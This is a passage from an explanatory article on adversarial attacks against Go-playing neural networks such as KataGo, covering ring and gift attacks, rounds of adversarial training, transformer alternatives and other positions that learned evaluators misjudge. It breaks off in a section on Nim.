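An experimenter could test this by giving the network a ring position, replacing the activations in those channels with those from the matching open position, and checking whether the evaluation becomes correct. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a target for such interventions but don't report trying one. Even a successful test wouldn't show how the earlier layers produced the wrong signal. To confirm Wu's account, someone would have to find the running totals and show that they grow as they go round the ring. In the discussion where Wu set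 out his hypothesis, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, reported that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting hadn't made much progress.

### Are convolutions to blame?

If the trouble comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer might avoid it, because each part of the board can use information from every other part within a single layer. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether this would help.

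Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. It had 16 layers and divided the board into patches of 2×2 points. They trained it for 563 V100 GPU-days, using only games it played against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the error by imitating KataGo. They estimate that it plays about as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly better than them with 65,536.

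The program misjudged rings too. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary. The program isn't superhuman at that setting, but it should still almost never lose to a player of novice strength. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer for 409 GPU-days. The new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

One of these games appears on the *Vision transformer* page of FAR AI's project website. The program completed its ring at move 248 and captured the group inside at move 255, which would normally have removed the danger. The adversary then built another group in the same space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

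As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. The adversary they had trained against the transformer beat this network too, so its attack didn't depend on a weakness specific to transformers. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

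Lack of depth is an unlikely explanation. If sixteen layers were too few to trace a long ring, the program should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But the adversary could still beat it on 13×13, and Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11×11 position with a ring that the program misjudged even with 512 visits. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge such rings correctly.

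The transformer received the same inputs as KataGo, including the hand-written ones, which could have caused both programs to fail. But ELF and Leela Zero also misjudge rings, and they don't use those hand-written inputs.

The experiment in *Vision transformer* shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. The paper says this rules out convolutional networks as the root cause, but a transformer could learn the same faulty way of counting. Although it can use information from distant stones directly, it still has to work out which of them belong to the group, and passing totals between adjacent stones is still an easy method that works on almost every group in its training data. The result therefore counts against only the part of Wu's account that depends on convolutions.

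### A hybrid that does better

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, obtained a more encouraging result with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. (This Wu is not KataGo's author.) The convolutions are meant to pick out local patterns, and the transformer blocks to relate them across the board.

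In tests on 9×9 boards against a set of KataGo networks, the best hybrid of convolutional and transformer blocks won 60.8% of games, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 39.9% for a pure transformer. For 19×19, the team trained a ten-block hybrid with three transformer blocks and compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks.

The team gave both networks an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. On 24 games with rings, taken from Wang and colleagues' collection, the mean squared error in judging the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A confident wrong answer gives an error of 4, and an answer of 0, which favors neither player, gives 1. The convolutional network therefore did worse than if it had always answered 0. The hybrid's error could have come from answers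 near 0, or from judging about three-quarters of the rings correctly and the rest completely wrong.

Both networks then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of the 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.91% of the 720 against the hybrid. Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points, but these treat all the games as independent, and games from the same opening probably tend to end the same way. If all 30 games from each opening had the same result, the margins would be closer to 18 points. Even then, the 46.5-point difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

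Nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid for this test, and the original adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one with far more search. The hybrid's 23.91% isn't directly comparable with those figures because its games began with a ring already on the board. The test shows that ResTNet handles those rings better than a similar convolutional network does, but it doesn't measure how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained against it.

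### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo moved to transformers in 2026, so the question can now be tested on networks that its developers consider generally much stronger than the older design for the same amount of computation. There seems to be no published test of whether a newly trained adversary can beat them with rings.

Such a test would need to compare a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same self-play games. KataGo has included ring positions in its training since December 2022, so a transformer tested alone might do well on them because of that training rather than its design. KataGo's project can train both kinds of network on the same games. Each network would also need its own adversary, since it might resist an attack only because the attack was developed against the other network.

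### Self-play or scarce data?

Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, now that convolutions appear to be ruled out. If both sides misjudge a doomed ring as safe, it survives, and the value network learns that it was safe.

The convolutional network in Ju and colleagues' 19×19 tests doesn't fit this explanation well, because it didn't learn from self-play. To save computation, the team trained both 19×19 networks on a million games between strong human players on Tygem. Players that strong would normally notice a doomed ring and capture it, so the results should mostly have been right. The network still lost 70% of its games from the ring openings.

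This suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the error. The evidence is limited, because a network trained on human games may be bad at complicated fights in general, and the team didn't test it on matching positions with the ring broken. But large rings are rare in human games, as they are in self-play. At Wu's rate of less than 0.1%, a million games would contain fewer than 1,000 of the relevant kind.

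There is also direct evidence that scarcity matters. After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, Wu reported that the network's policy and value predictions had shifted dramatically within two months and were still improving. Self-play can therefore correct at least some of the error when some games start from ring positions. Wang and colleagues also found that convolutional networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks became resistant to the original adversary at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

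Poor design and poor training could reinforce each other. One commenter suggested that both might be responsible, and imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general. It could learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to an adversary that builds them in another, and then forget the first lesson while learning the second.

Some later results fit this picture. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against a KataGo network that had trained on rings, its rings moved from the corner to the middle of one side. But when Tseng and colleagues put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence, the defenders could usually still beat the earlier adversaries with modest search. They probably kept this ability because their training data still included games from every earlier round.

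Those nine rounds also show that the problem can't simply be too few rings in training. During the defensive training, 18% of the program's games were against an adversary that built rings, hundreds of times the share that Wu estimated for ordinary play. The program learned to handle the rings in those games but still lost to new variants. Its training games may have lacked variety, because each round used a single adversary that favoured one kind of ring. To a person, the variants are so similar that, in Tseng and colleagues' judgment, anyone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

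## Can the weakness be trained away?

Large rings are rare in self-play, so an obvious remedy is to train KataGo on more of them. Its developers began doing this in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tried a more thorough version, in which a KataGo network and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The networks from both efforts withstood the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones, most of which still captured rings. A third defense, replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, also failed.

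Such defenses seemed promising in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, KataGo is far stronger than any person in ordinary play, and even a novice can learn from a short explanation how to stop a ring attack. In many other fields, making a system robust may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go involves no such fundamental trade-off, since a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

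### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, because a program can do well by one measure and badly by another.

Human robustness compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. Suppose an all-knowing observer can interrupt the program at any point and let the person decide instead. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when to interrupt, so the person doesn't need to know where the program is weak. This favors the person somewhat, because a Go problem is easier to solve once someone has pointed out that it exists.

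The word "intentionally" rules out habits that protect a player by luck. Some beginners rush to capture stones that couldn't escape anyway, which can deprive an attacker of stones it planned to use. As they improve, they stop wasting these moves and lose the protection.

Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games against the program while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments give only upper limits. If an adversary wins half its games after 1,000 GPU-days of training, the figure for a 50% win rate is 1,000 GPU-days or less. If it fails, the figure could still be below 1,000, because another method might have worked. The computation used to train the program itself is always an upper limit for a 50% win rate, since a copy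 of the program would win half the games.

Inference-compute robustness, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more. They compare this with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Each doubling of visits adds 150 to 250 Elo points, so the four doublings from 4,096 to 65,536 visits add roughly 600 to 1,000. A copy that stayed at 4,096 visits would therefore win between 0.3% and 3% of games, down from 50%. If an adversary's win rate falls much more slowly than this, extra search does little to fix the weakness.

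### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers already had a way to teach it positions that self-play rarely produces. They start about 14% of its training games from custom positions, including some from the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program without such positions, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening.

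Wu applied this method to rings, at first by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's attack. Online players kept finding rings in other configurations, and the developers added those too, until the share reached a few tenths of a percent.

The training worked against the original adversary, though it took several hundred million steps to greatly reduce the adversary's win rate. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the May 2023 network beat the adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games even when playing without search. A year earlier, KataGo had lost every game it played against the adversary without search. Tseng and colleagues report that a defended network with search never loses to the original adversary.

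Wang and colleagues then resumed training the original adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when the network used 4,096 visits and seven of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000. With only 40 games, the true win rate at 100,000 visits could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 33%. But the original adversary had won 72% of its games against an undefended network with ten million visits, so KataGo had clearly become harder to beat.

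Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, regularly replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network. The result, which they called the continuous adversary, won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that KataGo's training had stopped many easier versions of the attack from working, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one.

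### The gift attack

The team also looked for other kinds of attack by training an adversary from a much earlier version of the original one, which had not yet learned to rely on rings. After 1,697 more GPU-days, it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. It wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones when the rules prevent KataGo from taking one back.

Go players call the underlying pattern "sending two, returning one". Here is a simplified example, with KataGo as White (○) and the adversary as Black (●). The lower row is the edge of the board:

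```
  ○ ○ ● ● ●
  ○ a ○ b ●
```

Suppose Black's group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live. White's stone between *a* and *b* prevents Black from making an eye here, because White can connect it at *a* if Black threatens it. White should connect or leave the position alone. The gift attack succeeds when the game continues like this:

1. White plays at *b*. White's two stones now have only one liberty, at *a*.
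2. Black plays at *a* and captures both stones.
3. Black's new stone has one liberty, the point where White's first stone stood. White wants to play there and capture it, but this would recreate the board from before step 1, so positional superko forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black fills the empty point next to *b*, and *b* becomes Black's second eye.

White can escape by making a threat that Black has to answer, because the exchange changes the board and makes the recapture legal. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, explains that the attack therefore works best when the victim has few such threats.

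White's first move is pointless even without the superko rule, because the recapture would only restore the earlier position. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid, so it had the information to avoid the mistake. The attack depends on which superko rule is used. Situational superko would allow the recapture, because a different player would be next to move.

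In one sample game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when the offer was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on another such offer would bring the adversary's dead group back to life. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

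Extra search works well against this attack. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits, because the harm comes only a few moves after the gift. In a ring attack, the adversary can delay the capture until many more moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it.

The evidence suggests that the training on rings did not cause this new weakness. After the team reported the attack, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The gift adversary nevertheless won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. The adversary had probably learned to steer one particular network into these positions, which other networks would also misjudge if they reached them.

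### The May 2024 network

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the continuous adversary's attack to its training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, so its true win rate was probably below 2%. KataGo learned to resist these attacks faster than it had the original one.

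Tseng and colleagues then trained Wang and colleagues' 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network, using only 293 GPU-days. The new version won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when the team stopped because training against deeper searches was taking a lot of compute. They named it the big adversary because it induces KataGo to build larger, oblong rings. In one sample game at 65,536 visits, KataGo closed the ring with move 198, when it could no longer save the ring. The adversary captured it at move 233 and won by 120.5 points.

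The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with the continuous adversary's 27%. It hadn't trained against that network, and its last stage of training had used about a quarter as much compute. The 27% therefore understated how vulnerable the December network was, since each win rate reflects only what one adversary found.

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers released stronger, larger networks that same month, but the team would have had to rework its attack software to test them. KataGo has since moved to transformers, so these win rates may not apply to its current networks.

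### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers wanted a stronger program and devoted only a small share of its training to rings. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some playing strength for robustness. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the network against the latest adversary until the network's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved network.

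During the defensive stages, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The team chose this mix because, in preliminary tests, training too much on the adversary's games weakened KataGo's ordinary play, while training too little on them slowed its progress against the attack. In ordinary play at 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of games to the network it started from, a gap of about 107 Elo points. The team estimated that the final network was still far above human level.

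The network learned each defense quickly. In the first round, its win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. By the end of each defensive stage, it usually beat the latest adversary and all earlier ones if it had at least 16 visits. With 256 visits, its win rate against the latest adversary soon passed 95% but rarely reached 100%. In the last round, it still lost about 3% of its training games, even though its opponent's overall strategy was very weak.

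The adversaries kept producing new kinds of ring. In the first round, the adversary built a small living group inside the ring, and in the second it built a very large one. In rounds four to six, it claimed some territory, then let KataGo invade and cut off part of that territory, which completed the ring. In rounds seven and eight, the group inside contained kos. The ninth adversary converged on four stones in a diamond around an empty point.

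That last adversary trained for 1,005 GPU-days against the final network. It won 59% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It could also beat the network from every earlier round at 4,096 visits.

### New adversaries against the final network

The ninth adversary had developed alongside the defense, but an outside attacker would not have. The team therefore trained two more adversaries against the final network without using the networks from earlier rounds.

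The first started from the same early version as the gift adversary. Tseng and colleagues call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on the next move. It attacks rings that contain "bamboo joints", which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other.

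The adversary surrounds the ring, then threatens to cut the joints one after another. KataGo connects each time, but each connection fills one of the ring's liberties. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the threats began at move 217. KataGo connected at moves 218 and 220, made its fatal mistake at move 222, and lost the ring at move 223. It could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari.

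The atari adversary won 81% of games when the network used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, and it couldn't win at 8,192. The second new adversary, whose training continued from the original one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The team named it the stall adversary because it passes for its first few turns, though nobody knows whether the passing helps. In one game it didn't place a stone until move 9.

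These adversaries used 600 visits, more than a victim with 512. To test whether the extra search explained their wins, Tseng and colleagues cut the search of the gift, atari and stall adversaries. With 64 visits they still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and with no search they won between 13% and 29%.

The following table gives the main results, with compute measured in V100 GPU-days. "New training" is the compute used to adapt an existing adversary to the network, and "total" also includes the adversary's earlier training.

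| Network attacked | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate | New training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| | | 10 million | 72% | | |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% | | |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 | 1,861 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
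| | | 65,536 | 27% | | |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 3,671 |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | | |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 1,005 | 7,337 |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | | |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 1,237 | 1,401 |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | | |
| After nine rounds | Stall | 512 | 91% | 211 | 2,434 |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | | |

### The 92% and 90% figures

Tseng and colleagues report a higher win rate in the introduction to their paper, where they write that further training raised the original adversary's win rate against KataGo's defended network from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation that went into the defense. In the AAAI 2025 version, they add that an adversary trained with 26% of the computation that went into the nine-round network beat it in 90% of games. The introduction doesn't give the number of visits for either figure.

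The compute figures indicate which adversaries these are. Training the big adversary from the original one took 1,448 GPU-days, which is 8% of the about 18,400 that KataGo's training took from December 2022 to May 2024. The 26% matches the ninth-round adversary. These two adversaries won 75% and 59% of their games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the 92% and 90% almost certainly come from games in which it searched less. During training, each adversary had to win 90% of its games before facing a deeper search. The big adversary reached that rate at 512 visits and the ninth-round adversary at 256, so the 92% and 90% probably come from games with a few hundred visits. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games at that depth, but the defenses helped most at much higher visit counts.

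The compute percentages also depend on what counts as the defense. Nearly all of KataGo's training after December 2022 was ordinary self-play that would have happened anyway, so the 18,400 GPU-days greatly overstate the compute used for the defense. The 28,296 GPU-days for the nine-round network include KataGo's original training and the compute used for the earlier adversaries. The nine defensive stages took only 282 GPU-days. The ninth-round adversary's 7,337 GPU-days are therefore 26% of the network's total, but 26 times the compute used for the defensive stages alone.

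### How much did the training help?

Stopping a known attack takes much less compute than developing one. The defensive stages took between 8 and 85 GPU-days each, while training the adversaries took between 238 and 1,195 per round. In total, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defenses, partly because an adversary has to discover a weakness, whereas the defender starts with an opponent that already exploits it.

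The defenses also meant that new attacks took more computation to find, at least against a program that searches deeply. After 1,206 GPU-days of training, the original adversary won 94% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The atari adversary, with a similar amount of training, won 4% against the nine-round network. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, concludes that finding new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo.

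The advantage disappears with less search. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network. An attacker can also reuse an old adversary. Adapting one to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, about an eighth of the compute used for the original attack.

By the three definitions, the results are mixed. No defended network is human-robust, because an amateur could avoid the losing mistake in every type of attack. More search helps about as much as it should against the gift and atari adversaries, but less than it should against the strongest adversaries. Raising the May 2024 network from 4,096 to 65,536 visits reduced the big adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%, while a copy of KataGo left at 4,096 visits would have lost nearly every game to the network at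 65,536.

Some evidence suggests that the nine rounds protected KataGo better than its own developers' training did, though this is harder to establish. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against that network. The continuous adversary, which had trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5% against the nine-round network. This is what one would expect if the nine-round network could handle a wider range of rings.

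The failures of the atari and stall adversaries at 4,096 visits are weaker evidence. Training an adversary is unpredictable, as the original one's sudden improvement showed. In another attempt, the team started an adversary from KataGo's 2022 network, and its results didn't improve over 50 million training steps. With more training, the atari adversary might have improved suddenly too, or it might have stayed stuck. The ninth-round adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that an exploitable weakness remained.

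Some adversaries also learned to avoid losing but not to win. At one stage of its training, the gift adversary used ko fights to prolong its games, and 59% of them reached the 900-move limit, where the training software scored the board as it stood. The team first counted these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any ordinary loss, which eliminated them. An outside attacker would have to solve similar problems, so the GPU-days in the table understate the effort.

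### Too many kinds of ring

The defenses are limited because rings come in too many kinds for the developers to work through them all. As an invented example, if the ring's size, its location, the group inside it and the stones around it could each vary in ten ways that matter to the network, there would be 10,000 combinations. Nine rounds of training would cover only a few of them unless the network generalized from one kind to another.

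People generalize easily here, but the defended networks seem to have learned something narrower. They handled new games by the adversaries they had trained against, which they couldn't have done by memorizing individual positions, but they failed again when the ring contained a different group. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo doesn't represent ring shapes properly, even after training on many games that depended on them.

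The team nevertheless thinks that training on a large enough set of attacks might make a program fully robust. Nine adversaries are too few to rule this out, but the main obstacle is computing time. The team's attacks took an average of 568 GPU-days per round, so a hundred rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,511 that KataGo's entire training up to May 2024 required.

### Other proposals

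Tseng and colleagues suggest several other approaches but didn't test them. One is latent adversarial training, which simulates attacks with less computation. Researchers disturb the numbers inside the network directly and train it to give the right answer anyway, so they don't need an adversary that can steer a whole game into a trap. It is unknown whether such disturbances would resemble what happens inside KataGo when an unfamiliar ring appears on the board.

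Another approach is to replace ordinary self-play with a population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each new player learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones instead of only the latest. This is closer to the idealized self-play that solves rock-paper-scissors. A player that specialized in rings could remain in the mixture as long as it kept winning, so later players would have to learn to beat it. But some player would still have to discover the ring attack first, and the population would need many such specialists to cover every kind of ring.

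Game-theoretic methods are designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One of them, counterfactual regret minimization, has produced programs that beat professional poker players. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, learned to approximate a Nash equilibrium in a game whose tree of possible moves is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Its success shows that such methods can work in very large games, but it isn't evidence of robustness to a trained adversary. Results against strong players measure average-case performance, and KataGo also had excellent results against them.

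The last proposal is to let the defender keep training while it is under attack. All the adversaries in these experiments trained against a fixed network. A defender that could respond to each new attack with a few dozen GPU-days of training would need less compute than the attacker. The KataGo project already does this slowly, by adding positions from published attacks to its training. However, the defender can respond only to attacks it has already encountered, and an attacker with a private copy of KataGo can do all its training on that copy, so the defender would first encounter the attack in a game it lost.

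## What other positions do learned evaluators misjudge?

Programs that learned from self-play also misjudge positions that don't involve rings. Players noticed some of these in ordinary games. Researchers found others by building positions by hand, searching for them automatically, or checking programs against exact solutions. Most of these weaknesses are less serious than the one involving rings. Wang and colleagues single that one out because it persists even when programs search deeply, consistently decides the game, and doesn't depend on an exact position or sequence of moves.

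### Ladders

A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. In this diagram, White (○) has a stone with one liberty and tries to escape, and the numbers show the order of moves:

```
  . ● ● . . .
  ● ○ 1 2 . .
  . ● 3 5 6 .
  . . 4 . . .
  . . . . . .
```

White extends at 1, giving the group two liberties, and Black removes one at 2. White must extend again at 3, Black plays 4, and so on. At each turn, White has only one move that avoids immediate capture, and Black has only one that continues the chase. The pattern shifts one point diagonally every four moves, so a ladder that crosses the board takes dozens of moves.

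If the ladder reaches the edge, White runs out of room and loses every stone in the fleeing group. But if White already has a stone in the ladder's path, even on the far side of the board, the group connects to it and escapes, leaving Black's scattered stones in serious trouble.

People read ladders easily because there is only one line to follow. They are hard for a convolutional network because it has to relate two distant parts of the board with only empty points between them. Search helps, but it has to read the same ladder again in every variation it considers. For example, reading a 40-move ladder to the end takes at least 40 visits, so reading it in 50 variations takes at least 2,000. Wang and colleagues report that many programs misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move, especially early in the game.

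KataGo avoids the problem with a hand-written module that works out which stones the opponent could capture in a ladder and marks them in the network's input. This has a small drawback in rare positions where a player should chase stones in a ladder that doesn't work, because the forcing moves help to capture another group across the board. Since the input already shows that the ladder fails, KataGo may be less likely to examine the chase.

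Networks can learn part of the skill of reading ladders without a hand-written module. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, identified a very small set of the network's components that cause its judgments of ladders. Accuracy also depends on the network's design. On ladders from human games, Ju and colleagues measured 59% accuracy for their convolutional network and 80% for the hybrid that also did better on rings.

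### Large groups, openings and mirror play

Programs occasionally miss that a player can capture a very large group on the next move, even when an intermediate player would notice. They have little trouble counting the liberties of small groups. KataGo uses liberty counts computed by hand-written code, which reduces these errors.

Programs have also misplayed some complicated openings. Certain variations of the Flying Dagger require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage, and programs other than KataGo still play some of them badly. KataGo was given extra training on this opening, which was probably easier to fix than its play around rings because players had already studied the important variations and could list them.

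In mirror Go, a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. If White keeps this up to the end, the two sides have nearly equal areas and White wins because of komi. Black needs a move that White can't usefully copy. Programs usually have no special training against this, but in a long game, a move that is good for other reasons often breaks the symmetry. Copying occasionally wins a game when no such move comes up, but Wang and colleagues don't consider it a consistent weakness.

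KataGo's developers could repair its problems with ladders, liberties and openings only after someone noticed them. Wang and colleagues point out that a hand-written input can't correct a flaw nobody knows about, and that some known flaws are too hard to describe in code.

### A position built by hand

Wang and colleagues also constructed a position that a person can easily win but KataGo often loses. Black has several columns of stones, with two empty points between neighbouring columns. Black can win by connecting all the columns to surround a large white group on the right, then capturing it.

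Black can always do this. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at the other empty point. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two columns that are still separate. Yet when KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black.

The position is difficult for Black because a single wrong reply is fatal. If Black ignores White's move between two columns even once, White fills the other point and the columns can never connect there. If White makes 20 such threats and KataGo answers each one correctly 97.5% of the time, it would answer all 20 correctly in only about 60% of games, which would produce the observed 40% of losses.

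KataGo's success rate might be even lower against a better opponent, because KataGo also played White and may have missed chances to punish Black's mistakes. But the position looks nothing like one from a real game, and an opponent would first have to get KataGo to build those columns.

### Two extra stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues automated the search for misjudged positions. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that shouldn't matter, and checked whether the program's judgment changed.

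Lan and colleagues used a version of KataGo with 800 visits as the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if it was inside one player's territory and placing it changed the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. Since the examiner might make the same mistake as the program under test, they had it consider the move that was best before they added the stones.

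They tried two kinds of attack. A value attack succeeded if the extra stones moved the program's estimated chance of winning at least 50 percentage points away from the examiner's. A policy attack succeeded if the program chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

Without search, all four programs they tested were highly vulnerable. Two extra stones were enough for each kind of attack to succeed in at least 92% of 99 games against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF and a program called CGI. For KataGo with search, they used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had played against itself:

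| KataGo's visits | Value attack, two stones | Policy attack, two stones |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The results at 50 visits correspond to 11 and 13 of the 19 games, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 80% for the first and 43% to 87% for the second. KataGo isn't clearly superhuman at that setting either.

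These percentages also don't measure how often a random pair of stones misleads KataGo. An attack counted as successful if it worked at any point in a game, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. If KataGo had only a 1 in 600,000 chance of misjudging each altered position, independently of the others, about 63% of games would still contain at least one misjudged position.

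Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan, to check that people could recognise the mistakes. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could identify the program's new move as a losing one in every policy attack on a network without search, but in only 70% of policy attacks on a program with search. Search had removed many of the most obvious blunders, so the rest were harder to judge.

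The attack works partly because the networks rely too heavily on the last few moves, which they receive as input along with the board. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits no longer found the capture of a large white group after two stones were added elsewhere. When Lan and colleagues changed the history so that White's last move was near that group, even KataGo's network without search found the capture.

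This supports Wang and colleagues' criticism that the altered history is unrealistic. In that history, KataGo has just played a pointless move, which a strong program would rarely do. Lan and colleagues then tried averaging the policy network's output over the original history and a reordered one. This reduced the success rate of two-stone policy attacks on KataGo without search from 100% to 89%, and of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%. Half the average still came from the original history, so the test doesn't show how many errors would disappear without it.

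Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into these positions during a game. An opponent can waste its own moves but can't choose KataGo's, so most of their examples are useful for testing programs but not for beating them.

### Endgames with a known answer

In the examples so far, people or stronger searches decided whether a program was wrong. In some endgames, a solver can prove the right answer. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses positions in which safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. The solver works out each area exactly, then finds the best move overall.

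The hardest test positions were 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a slightly inferior move can lose. Over five runs, the stronger of two KataGo networks found a winning move in an average of 58% of these problems without search and 74% with 100 visits. It did much better on 126 positions from perfectly played endgames, scoring 94% without search and 98% with 100 visits. Many of those positions had several winning moves and fewer points left to fight over.

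More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased the visits from 100 to 102,400, the stronger network's success rate on the problems rose at first and then fell. In one problem, only a move at K1 wins, but after 25,600 visits almost all of KataGo's search was going to a losing move. Even with more than 200,000 visits, KataGo gave no move more than a 40% chance of winning. In another problem, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search continued.

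Husna and Müller attribute some of the mistakes to long corridors of empty points where several moves have almost the same value. KataGo often plays a simple capture that is worth slightly less. In matches against the solver, KataGo had 500 visits and kept its win in 90.8% of games from the easier endgames.

These errors are hard to exploit. Half a point matters only if the game is that close, so an opponent would first have to stay level with KataGo until the endgame, which very few people could do. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes of this general kind may depend more on making the player stronger than on making it more robust.

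### Sacrifices under the stones

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more striking errors by a small neural network. The network is part of a solver that also uses a search that can prove whether a group lives. Some of the network's errors involved *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave to capture some of the opponent's stones.

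The network's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one position that Black wins, the network gave White a value of 0.99. In a similar problem that White wins, it gave Black 0.99, but the search eventually lowered Black's value to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suggest that the pattern was too rare in the training data.

The solver could correct such errors much faster by storing local patterns that guarantee a win whatever happens on the rest of the board. With these patterns, it examined 46,557 positions to solve the first problem, compared with 522,342 for a version that recognised a position only if the whole board matched. An ordinary tree search doesn't store proven local results, which is also why it has to read the same ladder repeatedly.

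### Nim

Nim is much simpler than Go, and its exact solution is known for any number of heaps. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find a winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

```
  3 = 0 1 1
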